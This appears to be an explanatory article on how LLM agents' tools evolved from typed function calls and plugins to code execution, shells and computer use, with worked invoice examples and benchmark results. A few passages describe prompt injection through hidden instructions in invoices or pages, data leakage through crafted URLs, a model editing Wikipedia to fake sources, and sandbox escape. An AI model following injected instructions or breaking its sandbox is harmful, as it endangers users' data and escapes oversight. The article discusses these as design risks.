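# How LLM agents' tools moved from typed function calls to shells, code execution and computer use

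## What a tool interface is, and what makes one narrow or general

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, so on its own it can describe how to send an email or delete a file but cannot do either. An LLM agent is a model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model sees the result and chooses again until it has finished the task. Tools are the kinds of action the model can choose from, and an agent can act outside its own text only through tools that someone has connected to it.

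In 2023 most tools were narrow functions with a fixed name and fixed arguments, such as one that looked up the weather for a given city. Current products add much broader tools. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares six major coding agents, among them Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. All six combine a handful of built-in file tools with a shell, a program that runs text commands, which can in turn run other programs on the computer. Some products also give the agent a web browser or a whole desktop.

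*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses "tool interface" for the way an agent can act on its environment. The same model can do the same job through very different interfaces, and the interface affects the cost of the job and the damage the agent could do.

### The agent loop

The program around the model is called the harness. It starts by sending the model the user's request with a description of each available tool. The model replies with ordinary text or with a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The harness runs the code that matches the call, then sends the model the original messages, the model's reply and the result. The model may respond with another call, and the loop normally ends when a reply contains no tool call.

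Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model also doesn't see the code behind a tool. It receives a description of the tool beforehand and the result afterwards, and has to infer the rest. OpenAI documents the same cycle for its models, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes it as the core of Claude Code, its coding agent.

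All this text has to fit into the context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The window is measured in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that tool definitions, calls and results all use tokens. A turn is one reply by the model. Because the harness resends the earlier conversation with every request, a long result from the second turn still takes up room on the tenth. An interface that needs many turns or returns long results therefore adds tokens to every later request.

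A typed tool performs one kind of operation and has a fixed name and declared argument types. Anthropic's *Define tools* asks the developer for a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which lists the arguments and the values they may take. An invented tool for reading a company's invoices could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "list_invoices",
  "description": "Return all invoices with the given status, with number, customer ID, amount and due date.",
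  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "status": {"type": "string", "enum": ["paid", "open", "overdue"]}
    },
    "required": ["status"]
  }
}
```

To use it, the model emits a call such as this one, plus an ID by which the harness matches the result to the call:

```json
{"type": "tool_use", "name": "list_invoices", "input": {"status": "overdue"}}
```

The argument can take three values, and the harness can reject anything else. Nothing the model writes in that field will delete an invoice, because the function contains no code for deleting. A company that deploys an agent can read through its catalog, the set of typed tools it has approved, and work out fairly well what the agent can do.

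No such reading is possible with a shell. Anthropic's *Bash tool* (bash is the most common shell) describes a tool with one field that matters, `command`, which accepts any string. The developer writes no schema, since Anthropic has built it into the model. The harness keeps one shell process alive between calls, so a file that the agent creates in one step is still there in the next. The definition takes 325 tokens on recent Claude models, which is very little for a tool that can start any program on the machine. A shell is a general-purpose tool, meaning its input can express operations that its maker never listed. OpenAI's guide makes a related distinction between functions defined by a schema and custom tools that accept free text.

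### One task through four interfaces

In this example, an agent has to find a company's three largest overdue invoices and write to each customer. The company has 400 overdue invoices, each about 50 tokens long, and the three largest belong to different customers. The company and its figures are invented, but the mechanics follow the documentation.

With typed calls, the agent has three tools, `list_invoices`, `get_customer` and `send_email`. On its first turn it requests the overdue invoices, and all 400 are added to the context window, using about 20,000 tokens. The tool does not sort, so the model has to find the three largest by reading the list. It looks up three customers on the second turn, sends three emails on the third and reports back on the fourth. The job therefore takes seven calls over four turns if the harness accepts several calls in one reply, or eight turns if it accepts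 only one. Even in the four-turn version, the model processes the invoice list three times, a total of 60,000 tokens, although it needs only three lines of the list.

The agent could also have read the paid invoices, looked up other customers and sent any text to any address, so a small catalog doesn't guarantee safety. If a customer had hidden an instruction in an invoice and the model had followed it, these three approved tools would have been enough to send the customer list to a stranger, though not to alter an invoice.

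The second interface keeps the catalog and changes how the agent uses it. In programmatic tool calling the model writes a program that calls the typed tools as functions:

```python
invoices = list_invoices(status="overdue")
largest = sorted(invoices, key=lambda i: i["amount"], reverse=True)[:3]
for inv in largest:
    customer = get_customer(id=inv["customer_id"])
    send_email(to=customer["email"],
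               subject=f"Invoice {inv['number']} is overdue",
               body=f"Our records show {inv['amount']} outstanding.")
print("Sent:", [inv["number"] for inv in largest])
```

Each time the program reaches one of these functions, it pauses. The harness runs the typed tool and returns the result to the program, which keeps the result out of the context window, as Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* explains. The same seven calls take place, but the model sees only the final printed line and takes two turns, one to write the program and one to report. In Anthropic's example, a budget check on 20 employees, one script replaces 20 round trips and reduces hundreds of kilobytes of expense items to a few lines. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a version in which the model writes JavaScript and the application decides which tools a program may call.

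The model writes the letter before it has seen any invoices. If each letter should reflect the customer's history, the program has to stop and print that history, and the model needs a third turn to read it. Anthropic considers the method a poor fit for this sort of work, where every step depends on the model's reading of the previous one.

The agent could have done the same things as before, only faster. If it leaves out the `[:3]`, it emails 400 customers in one run. But the harness still handles each email as a separate typed call, so a cap of ten emails per task would stop the loop after the tenth.

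For the shell, suppose that the accounts sit in a database file on a machine that also has a mail program. The agent spends one turn listing the files and printing the structure of the database. On the next it runs a single command:

```bash
sqlite3 -separator ' ' accounts.db \
  "SELECT c.email, i.number, i.amount
   FROM invoices i JOIN customers c ON c.id = i.customer_id
   WHERE i.status = 'overdue' ORDER BY i.amount DESC LIMIT 3" |
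while read -r email number amount; do
  echo "Our records show $amount outstanding." |
    mail -s "Invoice $number is overdue" "$email"
done
```

Including the final report, the agent took three turns, and it would have needed only two if the user had told it where the data was. Nobody had to write a tool for invoices. But the agent could also have marked every invoice as paid, copied the database to another server, or opened any other file that the shell's user account can read.

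The last interface is computer use, in which the agent works a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* provides 17 actions, including `left_click`, which takes a pixel position, and `type`, which takes a string. Suppose the accounting program has a button for payment reminders. The agent takes three turns to capture a screenshot, open the invoice list, and filter and sort it. It then takes three turns per customer to open the invoice, open the draft reminder, and send it and go back. The closing report brings the total to 13 turns. This assumes that the model bundles its clicks with the screenshot that follows, as Anthropic's current version permits. At one action per turn, the job takes 28 turns. The twelve screenshots, at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens each, add 12,000 to 22,000 tokens to the approximately 4,500 used by the tool definitions.

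Computer use is the slowest way to send three emails, but it requires the least from the software. According to Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use*, it works in applications "that were never built for automation". It also lets the agent do anything a person at that desk could do, such as issue a credit note, change a customer's bank details, or close the accounting program and open something else.

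The invoice job probably overstates the advantage of code, because its steps are known in advance. Mak and colleagues measured how many tool calls agents made on simulated work in a software company, not counting operations inside a program or a command. The median was 14.0 per task with typed tools alone, 12.8 with a shell alone and 8.8 with programs over the typed tools. On a second set of tasks, from banking, consulting and law, the medians were 13.0, 7.5 and 9.5. Both forms of code reduced the median number of calls by less than half, and which form saved more depended on the work.

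### Expressiveness and reach

When people call a shell "more powerful" than a typed tool, they tend to combine two properties that a designer can set separately, expressiveness and reach. Expressiveness is how much the agent can specify in a single action, and it depends on the action's format. A typed call specifies one operation, while a program can contain loops and conditions, and a shell command can also contain pipes, which feed the output of one program into the next. Reach is everything the agent can read or change through the tool, and it depends on the files, accounts and network connections available to the code that carries out the action.

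An agent may be able to write any program and still have few ways to act on its environment. In the version of programmatic tool calling that Mak and colleagues built, the model writes Python, but the runtime provides no shell, and the program can act on the environment only through the tools in the catalog. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* lets the agent run bash as well as Python, but in a container without internet access, where it can touch only the files in its workspace. The agent can't send an email from there unless a developer makes `send_email` callable from inside the container.

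A tool with a narrow, typed interface can also have broad reach. Anthropic's documentation of programmatic tool calling includes an example tool named `query_database`, which declares a single argument, a string called `sql`. It is as typed as `list_invoices`, but the string may hold any query in SQL, the standard database language, and one call can erase a table if the tool's database login has permission to write. The schema guarantees only that the argument is a string. SQL is itself an expressive language, but a tool can have broad reach even when its calls are simple. For example, a tool that reads one file at a given path can read any file on the disk if the harness runs it under an administrator's account and doesn't check paths.

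Mouse and keyboard control is the clearest example of an interface that is typed but still general. A click is a pair of numbers with declared types, but its meaning depends entirely on what is on the screen.

| Interface | Turns for the invoice job | What one action can express | Reach in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed calls | 4 | One listed operation | Reading invoices and customers, sending email |
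| Program over typed tools | 2 | Loops, conditions, sorting | Same as typed calls |
| Shell | 3 | Loops, conditions, pipes, any installed program | Whatever the shell's user account can read, change or connect to |
| Mouse and keyboard | 13 | One click, key press or piece of typed text | Whatever the logged-in person can do on that desktop |

Even careful work blurs the distinction. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) calls a tool narrow if it operates in a constrained environment and general if it opens an unconstrained one. This is close to defining generality by reach. Stein's examples of general tools are controlling a web browser and running arbitrary code. The browser fits the definition, but arbitrary code fits only if the machine it runs on is open to the outside, and Anthropic's container is not. Stein's example of a narrow action tool is one that sends cryptocurrency, so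 narrowness alone is a poor guide to the stakes.

Expressiveness and reach are easy to confuse because, in ordinary products, highly expressive tools also have large reach. A coding agent's shell, for example, usually runs on the user's machine with the user's privileges. The two are also hard to separate in experiments. Mak and colleagues wrote 60 typed tools to cover the operations that the tasks in their simulated company required, but a shell could contact parts of the company's services that those tools left out. When the shell does better than the typed tools in such a test, some of the advantage may come from reach rather than expressiveness.

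### Two questions about the general tool

Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of use, as measured by downloads. Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a computer or a browser. Downloads do not show how often agents called a tool, but that limitation alone is unlikely to explain so large a shift.

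The savings in turns and tokens seen in the invoice job cannot fully explain why developers keep adding general tools. A program over typed tools was the most efficient of the four interfaces and needed no extra reach. Mouse and keyboard took by far the most turns, yet developers add them anyway. Part of the attraction must be the reach itself, or being spared the work of writing typed tools.

The other question is whether a limit that a company sets on a narrow tool still holds when the agent has another tool that reaches the same data, and if not, where the limit has to be enforced. A catalog without a delete function limits the agent only while the catalog is all it has. Once the agent also has a shell with access to the database, it can delete the invoice there. Rules on permitted file paths have the same problem. Zhong and colleagues point out that a harness can enforce these rules on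 its built-in tools because it implements those tools, but it does not implement the programs that a shell starts.

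## Up to 2023: hand-built actions, plugins and function calling

The idea of letting an AI system operate a whole computer is older than ChatGPT. OpenAI tried it in 2016 with agents that learned some video games quickly but struggled with ordinary browser tasks. When researchers began connecting language models to the outside world a few years later, they gave the models only a handful of commands, each written by hand for one purpose.

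### Learning to use a screen, 2016–2018

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) gave agents one interface to about a thousand games, websites and other programs. The agent received the pixels of a remote desktop and sent back key presses and mouse movements. It needed no access to a program's source code, and OpenAI pointed out that the same interface would also work for editing a spreadsheet or using a terminal.

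These agents were reinforcement learning programs, not language models. Such a program starts with random actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a reward. For many games the reward was the score on the screen, which a separate neural network read from the pixels. After an hour of training, one agent scored +17 at Pong on a scale from −21 to 21. Human players managed only −11 because the game ran so fast. Training also worked on several racing games after some standard adjustments.

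Browser tasks were harder. OpenAI built 80 small ones, called Mini World of Bits, ranging from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email client. An agent that clicks and types at random will eventually hit the button, but it will almost never write the correct reply, so it has no reward to learn from. OpenAI had this problem on some tasks and got around it by training agents to imitate recordings of people. It described an agent that could handle all of Universe as "far outside the reach of current techniques".

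Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *World of Bits*, applied the approach to tasks on the internet, still using low-level keyboard and mouse actions. They got adequate results but concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*. Gur, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate the Web*, soon closed part of this gap, reaching a 100% success rate on several of the difficult tasks without human demonstrations. But the tasks used benchmark forms of up to 100 elements, and an agent trained only on such forms has little general knowledge to apply to an unfamiliar website.

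Interest in the benchmark then faded. The *Web Navigation* chapter of a reinforcement learning textbook published by Packt calls it commonly overlooked and "a bit abandoned". OpenAI returned to the idea years later with far better models. Its ChatGPT agent controls a computer through its screen, and according to The Decoder, the team used the codename "World of Bits 2" for that part of the work.

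### Four short lists of actions

Language models had the general knowledge that the screen agents lacked. The ones available in 2021 could not see a screen, but they could write a line of text that a program could treat as a command. Four papers built on this between December 2021 and February 2023: *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) from OpenAI, *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend et al., 2022) from AI21 Labs, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) from Princeton and Google, and *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023), mainly from Meta.

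| System | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| WebGPT | Search Bing; follow a numbered link; find text on the page; quote a passage; scroll down; scroll up; jump to the top; go back; stop and answer; stop without answering |
| MRKL | Call modules such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database |
| ReAct, on Wikipedia | `search[entity]` for the first five sentences of a page; `lookup[string]` for the next sentence containing a phrase; `finish[answer]` |
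| Toolformer | Ask a question-answering system; search Wikipedia; calculate with the four basic operations; get today's date; translate a phrase into English |

Nearly all the tools in the table look something up or calculate. None of them sends a message or makes a purchase, and only the database module could have changed stored data.

Arithmetic shows what models gained from tools. In the system that Karpas and colleagues built, a language model acts as a router that picks a module, such as a calculator, and extracts the inputs from the user's sentence. They trained it on sums of single-digit numbers, and in tests it handled additions of up to nine digits without an error. GPT-3, working without a calculator, got 80% of three-digit additions right and 9% of five-digit ones. Those 2020 figures don't describe current models, but they explain why adding a calculator seemed worthwhile.

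The calculator was always correct, so every error came from the model passing it the wrong numbers or the wrong operation. These errors were common when the wording changed. A router trained on problems written in digits solved 16% of problems with the numbers written as words. Training on numbers written as words raised this to 99%. Each module needed careful training like this to be reliable.

Teaching a model to use its commands was much of the work in all four projects, and each group did it differently. The format of the browser commands was new to GPT-3, so Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 recordings of humans answering questions with the same browser and trained the model to imitate them. They also collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers and used them to train a second model that chose the best of 64 attempts. Judges preferred the final answers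 to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. The model and the demonstrators had the same ten commands, which were evidently enough for researching a question.

Schick and colleagues had the model produce its own training data. It read ordinary text and proposed places where a tool call might help. In a sentence stating that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, it might insert `Calculator(400 / 1400)` just before the percentage. The researchers ran each proposed call and checked whether the result made the words that followed easier to predict. They measured this by the loss, a number that is high when the model finds the actual text surprising, and they kept a call only if

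$$L^{-} - L^{+} \geq \tau$$

Here $L^{+}$ is the loss when the model is given the call and its result. $L^{-}$ is the lower of two losses, one without any call and one with the call but no result. Including the second keeps a call from passing the test merely because its wording gives the answer away. The threshold $\tau$ is the minimum improvement required. The losses cover only the next five tokens and give the nearest the most weight, which encourages calls right where the model needs the information.

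The researchers then trained the model on the text with the surviving calls left in. When the trained model wrote a call, the surrounding program paused it, ran the tool, inserted the result and let the model continue. The model had 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, yet it filled in missing facts better than GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Much of this advantage came from the question-answering tool, a separate language model trained for this sort of question, which Toolformer consulted in 98% of cases. The tests allowed at most one tool call per input, to keep the model from calling tools endlessly, so Toolformer could not look something up and then decide what to look up next.

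ReAct needed no training. Yao and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, six for one set of questions and three for another. Each example alternated between a written thought, an action and an observation, which was the text returned by Wikipedia. The model continued this pattern until it called `finish`. Current agent products use the same loop on a much larger scale.

ReAct checked factual claims more accurately than the same model reasoning without tools (60.9% against 56.3%), but did slightly worse on questions that required combining several Wikipedia articles (27.4% against 29.4%). The researchers had deliberately kept the search tool weak, and it had found nothing useful in 23% of the failures they examined. ReAct did better in a text game set in a simulated household, where it solved 71% of the games with its best set of examples. Without written thoughts, the model solved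 45% with its best set.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the reason for that last result. It reports that performance in the household game depended on how closely the examples resembled the task, not on the alternation of thoughts and actions or the content of the thoughts. Replacing words in the examples with synonyms was enough to disturb performance. If so, a few examples in a prompt were a weak way to teach a model a new set of tools, because a developer would have had to write new examples for each kind of task.

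### From plugins to function calling

In March 2023 OpenAI opened ChatGPT to tools that other companies had built. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* lists twelve initial partners, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Wolfram. To make a plugin, a company needed an API, a set of addresses on its server to which other programs can send requests. It wrote a specification in OpenAPI, a standard format for listing each address and the arguments it accepts, and added a short manifest with two descriptions of the plugin, one for people and one for the model.

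Users chose which plugins to switch on at the start of a conversation, and ChatGPT put the documentation for those plugins into the model's context. When a request seemed to fit a plugin, the model wrote a call, and ChatGPT sent it to the plugin provider's server and passed the response back to the model. A user could ask in plain language for a flight and have the model search a travel site's live data. The model didn't have to be trained on that site because it worked from the documentation alone.

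All of this took place inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (June 13, 2023) announced that developers could use the same mechanism in their own software. One of its examples is a weather function that takes a location and a unit, which the schema restricts to `celsius` or `fahrenheit`. When asked about the weather in Boston, the model can reply with `{"location": "Boston", "unit": "fahrenheit"}`, written in JSON, a standard text format for named values. The developer's program then runs the function and returns the result, as a harness does in the agent loop.

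The developer Simon Willison noted at the time that OpenAI's function calling was effectively the ReAct pattern. The main difference was that OpenAI had trained its models to recognise when a function was needed and to answer in the right format, so a developer no longer had to supply recordings or worked examples, only a schema.

But training makes valid output likely, not certain. A model could still leave out a bracket, invent an argument or give the unit as `kelvin`, and the developer's code had to catch the error and perhaps ask again. Constrained decoding removes this problem. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. With constrained decoding, the software works out which tokens could still lead to an output that fits the schema. If $V$ is the set of these tokens and $p(t)$ is the model's own probability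 for token $t$, the software replaces it with

$$p'(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(t)}{\sum_{s \in V} p(s)} & \text{if } t \in V \\[1ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and picks the next token from the new probabilities. Once the model has written `"unit": "`, it can continue only with a token that begins one of the two permitted words. `kelvin` is impossible, however likely the model considered it. Schick and colleagues had already used the simplest form of the trick. To test their model without tools, they set the probability of the token that opens a call to zero. OpenAI offered the full version for function calling from August 2024, under the name Structured Outputs.

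The guarantee covers only the form of a call, and it doesn't hold if the output hits a length limit before the object is complete. A correctly formed weather call can still contain the wrong city. A schema also doesn't restrict what goes into a free-text argument. OpenAI's June 2023 examples already include a function called `sql_query`, which accepts any query, like the `query_database` tool in the previous section.

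### What became of plugins

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, already had doubts about plugins by the time function calling appeared. Startup founder Raza Habib, one of about twenty people at a private meeting with Altman, published an account of it titled *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*. Fortune (2023) reported that the post was taken down at OpenAI's request, but copies survived. In one copy, Habib reports Altman's view that plugins other than browsing did not yet have product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted the product as it was. Altman thought many companies believed they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT when they really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. Function calling, released within weeks, gave companies a way to build ChatGPT into their apps.

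This is a second-hand report of one remark, and OpenAI published no usage figures alongside it. The limited other evidence is consistent with it. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, reported daily use of browsing and Code Interpreter, OpenAI's tool for running Python, but had not found a third-party plugin worth keeping. Matt Rickard, in a post of the same title, suggested that plugins might be unpopular because the model chose the wrong one or failed to chain several calls, or because nobody had built a compelling one yet. Rickard also doubted that a chat window was the right place for plugins, since people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website.

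The store still grew to roughly a thousand plugins. In November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build without programming, and removed plugins from the ChatGPT home screen, as Gizmodo reported. Users could not start new plugin conversations after March 19, 2024 and could continue old ones only until April 9, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins.

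The failure is therefore much stronger evidence against one particular store for typed tools than against typed tools in general. Zapier, a company that connects business software and one of the original twelve partners, now directs its former plugin users to a service based on the Model Context Protocol. The service offers more than 40,000 actions across 9,000 apps.

### Code Interpreter

The March 2023 announcement also included Code Interpreter. Unlike the partners' plugins, it let the model write any Python program and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access. The session lasted for the whole conversation, so the model could load a file in one step and work on it in the next. Users could upload files and download the results. In early trials, people found it especially useful for solving mathematical problems, analysing and charting data, and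 converting files between formats.

File conversion shows why one general tool could replace many narrow ones. A typed tool that turns a spreadsheet into a PDF can't convert a photograph, and covering every direct conversion among ten formats would take 90 separate functions. With Code Interpreter, the model writes a few lines of code for whichever conversion the user needs, as long as the sandbox has a suitable Python library. If the conversion fails, the model can read the error message and try something else.

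The model could have done part of the invoice job from the previous section in the sandbox. A user could have exported the invoices to a file, uploaded it and asked for the three largest overdue amounts, with an optional chart, without the accounting company having to build a plugin. The model could also have drafted the three emails, but the user would have had to send them because OpenAI had cut the sandbox off from the internet.

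OpenAI acknowledged that a sandbox without internet access was less useful, but called it "the right initial tradeoff" and described plugins from other companies as the "safety-first" way to connect its models to the outside world. In the March 2023 design, those plugins could perform only the operations that their makers had listed. OpenAI could let the model write any program in the sandbox because the program could reach almost nothing outside it. A coding agent's shell on the user's own machine usually has no such barrier.

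### The case for narrow tools

Developers in 2023 had good reasons to prefer typed tools, some of which stemmed from the limits of the models at the time. A model that struggled to chain several calls was unlikely to do better with an open-ended command line. A short list of operations gave it fewer ways to go wrong, and the code behind each operation did the same thing every time.

Typed calls are also easy to check before they run. One line of code can reject a negative invoice amount or an email address outside the company, because the amount and the address are each in a known field. WebGPT's browser did this crudely by ignoring any text that was not one of its ten commands. A Python program is far harder to check, since the email address might appear only after the program has joined two strings or read a file.

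The strongest argument for hand-built actions at the time was that they limited what a model was able to do. Nakano and colleagues reasoned that if their model could fill in web forms, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. No human demonstrator would have taught it to do this, but reinforcement learning would probably have reinforced the behaviour if the model had stumbled on it. They therefore limited it to sending searches to Bing and following existing links. Yao and colleagues left out dangerous actions for the same reason. Their model could press "buy" in a simulated shop but could not buy a real product or edit Wikipedia.

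OpenAI restricted the ChatGPT browser to GET requests, the type that a browser sends to fetch a page, which ruled out submitting forms. The company said this reduced the risks but did not eliminate them. One remaining risk is data leakage. If an agent can compose its own addresses, it can leak a user's data by requesting a page with the data written into the address.

Narrow tools also left a record that people could follow. Nakano and colleagues stressed that anyone could inspect WebGPT's whole browsing session and look up the passages it quoted. Karpas and colleagues saw a similar benefit in their modules, because users knew where an answer came from if the calculator produced it. A company's auditor can read a log entry showing that the agent called `send_email` with a given recipient without being a programmer.

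Narrow tools still carried risks, and the companies knew it. OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and carry out prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in a page or message. In June 2023, OpenAI pointed to a working demonstration of such an attack and advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask the user before sending an email, posting online or making a purchase. A schema can't prevent such misuse, because a malicious email and a legitimate one may have the same form.

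The permissions argument rested partly on how weak the models were. Nakano and colleagues conceded that a sufficiently capable system might find a way around its restricted browser, but considered the risk very low because WebGPT was far less capable than that. They wanted the burden of proof for giving models web access to rise as models improved.

Users felt the limits of narrow tools more immediately. Someone had to foresee each operation, write it, describe it to the model and keep it working. When no existing plugin covered a request, the user could only wait for a new one or export the data and upload it to Code Interpreter.

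## 2024–2025: code and shell commands as the agent's actions

Code Interpreter let ChatGPT run any Python program, but it was one tool among many, and the model still called the others through structured requests. During 2024, researchers began to make code the agent's main way of acting. One group had the model call all its tools from Python. Another gave the model a shell and found that it needed a lot of help using it. A year later, the group removed most of that help.

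### Python in place of JSON

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen et al., 2024) proposed CodeAct, in which each of the agent's actions is Python code. The harness runs the code in an interpreter and returns the printed output, or the error message if the code fails. The agent's tools are Python functions, which the model can combine using loops and conditionals. The model can also import Python packages, so nobody has to write a special tool for drawing a chart or fitting a statistical model.

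The interpreter keeps its variables from one action to the next. Suppose that the agent from the invoice example has to add up all overdue amounts and starts with this:

```python
invoices = list_invoices(status="overdue")
print(sum(i["total"] for i in invoices))
```

The invoices have no field called `total`, so Python stops with the message `KeyError: 'total'`. The model reads the message and prints one invoice to see which fields exist:

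```python
print(invoices[0])
```

It finds a field called `amount` and tries again:

```python
print(sum(i["amount"] for i in invoices))
```

The list of 400 invoices stayed in the variable `invoices`, so the agent fetched it once and never had to read it. Python already produces error messages for human programmers, so nobody had to write one for the agent. With JSON calls, each tool's developer has to decide what the model will see when a call fails.

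Code might help an agent for two reasons. Models are trained on a great deal of Python, so they may make fewer mistakes in it than in an unfamiliar format. Or the advantage may come from loops and variables, which let one action replace several. Wang and colleagues tested each explanation in a separate experiment, using the same 17 models in both.

To test the effect of familiarity alone, Wang and colleagues used the API-Bank benchmark and asked for exactly one tool call per task, so that Python's loops would give it no advantage. Models wrote the call as a Python function call, a JSON object or a line of text in a fixed format. For most models, Python did as well as the other formats or better, and its advantage was clearest among open models, whose weights anyone can download. JSON was consistently the weakest format for open models but did well with proprietary ones. Wang and colleagues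 suspected that the companies had trained their models specifically to produce JSON, and OpenAI had been doing so since it introduced function calling in 2023. A developer who used a proprietary model and needed only single calls therefore had little reason to switch from JSON to Python.

Testing the other explanation required tasks that combine several tools. The researchers knew of no benchmark that allowed a fair comparison of formats, so they wrote M³ToolEval. Its 82 tasks cover areas such as finance, travel planning and web browsing, each with its own hand-written tools. The model saw no worked examples and had ten turns to find each answer.

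The best model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, solved 61 tasks (74.4%) with Python, 44 (53.7%) with the text format and 43 (52.4%) with JSON. The paper's headline claim of a success rate up to 20% higher refers to this gap of about 20 percentage points. The success rate of an older model, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, rose even more, from 26.8% with JSON to 51.2% with Python. GPT-4 Turbo also needed fewer turns with Python, averaging 5.5 against 7.7 with text and 7.6 with JSON.

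Python's advantage across all 17 models is weaker than these two results suggest. It was the best format for 12 of them, including two three-way ties, one between formats that all scored zero. The open models solved at most 15.9% of tasks in any format, too few to tell us much about the formats. Python was best for seven of the nine proprietary models. Claude Instant, a small and cheap model, solved 31.7% of tasks with JSON but only 20.7% with Python. Writing a correct program with several calls is harder than writing one call, and a weak model can lose more from its mistakes than it gains from using loops.

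Agents had the same hand-written tools in every format, so the gain on M³ToolEval comes mostly from being able to combine those tools in code, rather than from access to more tools. The Python agents could also do arithmetic and process text without calling a tool, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate that effect.

Wang and colleagues also showed that a small model could learn to work this way. They recorded about 7,000 runs by stronger models, favouring runs in which the model made an error and then fixed it, and trained two open 7-billion-parameter models on these recordings and ordinary conversations. The Mistral-based model solved 12.2% of M³ToolEval, up from zero for the standard chat version of Mistral, while the Llama 2-based model still solved none.

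The 2024 paper also warned that an agent that can freely execute code in a sandbox might, in the worst case, break out of it and carry out cyberattacks. It compared this scenario to science-fiction films but still called for better safety mechanisms.

### Commands designed for a language model

A shell on a real machine is harder for an agent to use than Python functions written for an experiment, because its commands have dozens of options and often print far too much or nothing. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models are a new kind of computer user and need their own interface, as human programmers benefit from a good code editor.

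The Princeton group tested this on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real problems that people had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and the text of the report, and has to change the code to fix the problem. The attempt counts as a success if the changed code passes a set of tests that the agent never sees. The best system before SWE-agent had solved 3.8% of the problems. It retrieved relevant files and had the model write a fix in one go, without being able to run anything.

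A plain shell gave the model trouble mainly with editing. To change a few lines, it could either write out the entire file again or use a command such as this one:

```bash
sed -i 's/total_degree > 3/total_degree >= 3/' solvers/diophantine.py
```

The command changes every line in the file that contains the phrase and prints nothing, so the model gets no feedback on whether it changed the right line, wrong ones or none. Replacing several lines at once is even more awkward.

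SWE-agent added a small set of commands on top of the shell. `open` shows a file in a scrollable window of 100 numbered lines. `edit 404:407`, followed by new text, replaces lines 404 to 407 and then displays the result. Before accepting an edit, SWE-agent runs a linter, which checks code for errors such as wrong indentation. If the edit would break the file, SWE-agent discards it, shows the model the error and prompts it to try again. Search commands return at most 50 results. If there are more, they return none and prompt the agent to narrow the search. SWE-agent shortens all but the last five command outputs to a single line each to save room in the context window.

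With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the full benchmark. Yang and colleagues then removed or changed one part at a time on a subset of 300 tasks, a procedure called ablation:

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| SWE-agent as designed | 18.0% |
| Without the worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| Without the search commands | 15.7% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| Full history kept in the context window | 15.0% |
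| File window of 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Whole file shown at once | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Plain shell, with a worked example | 11.0% |
| Without the edit command | 10.3% |
| Plain shell, without a worked example | 7.3% |

The paper's introduction reports a 10.7 percentage point advantage over a plain shell, but that compares SWE-agent with a worked example to a shell without one. The gap is 7.0 points if both have the example and 9.0 if neither does, which is still large. The smaller differences in the table are less certain, since one percentage point is only three tasks.

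Most of the benefit depended on the edit command. Without it, SWE-agent did no better than the plain shell, even with its file viewer and search commands. Editing remained difficult even with the linter. In 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark, the model made at least one edit that the linter rejected. An edit attempt had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%.

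A special command could also make the agent perform worse. One version of the search tool showed results one at a time with `next` and `previous`, as editors for human programmers do. The model tended to call `next` until it had looked at every match, which used up its budget. It solved 12.0% of the tasks with this tool, compared with 15.7% with no special search commands.

The agent in SWE-agent could run any Linux command in the shell throughout, and its special commands gave it more reliable ways to do things it could already do. The paper is nonetheless sometimes taken as evidence for typed tools and against the shell.

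### The same group drops its commands

In 2025 the group behind SWE-agent, by then at Princeton and Stanford, released mini-SWE-agent. It has no file viewer, no search commands and no editor, only bash. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, pointed out that it did not even use function calling. The model wrote a command in its ordinary reply, and the program picked it out of the text. In simplified form, the loop looks like this:

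```python
while not finished:
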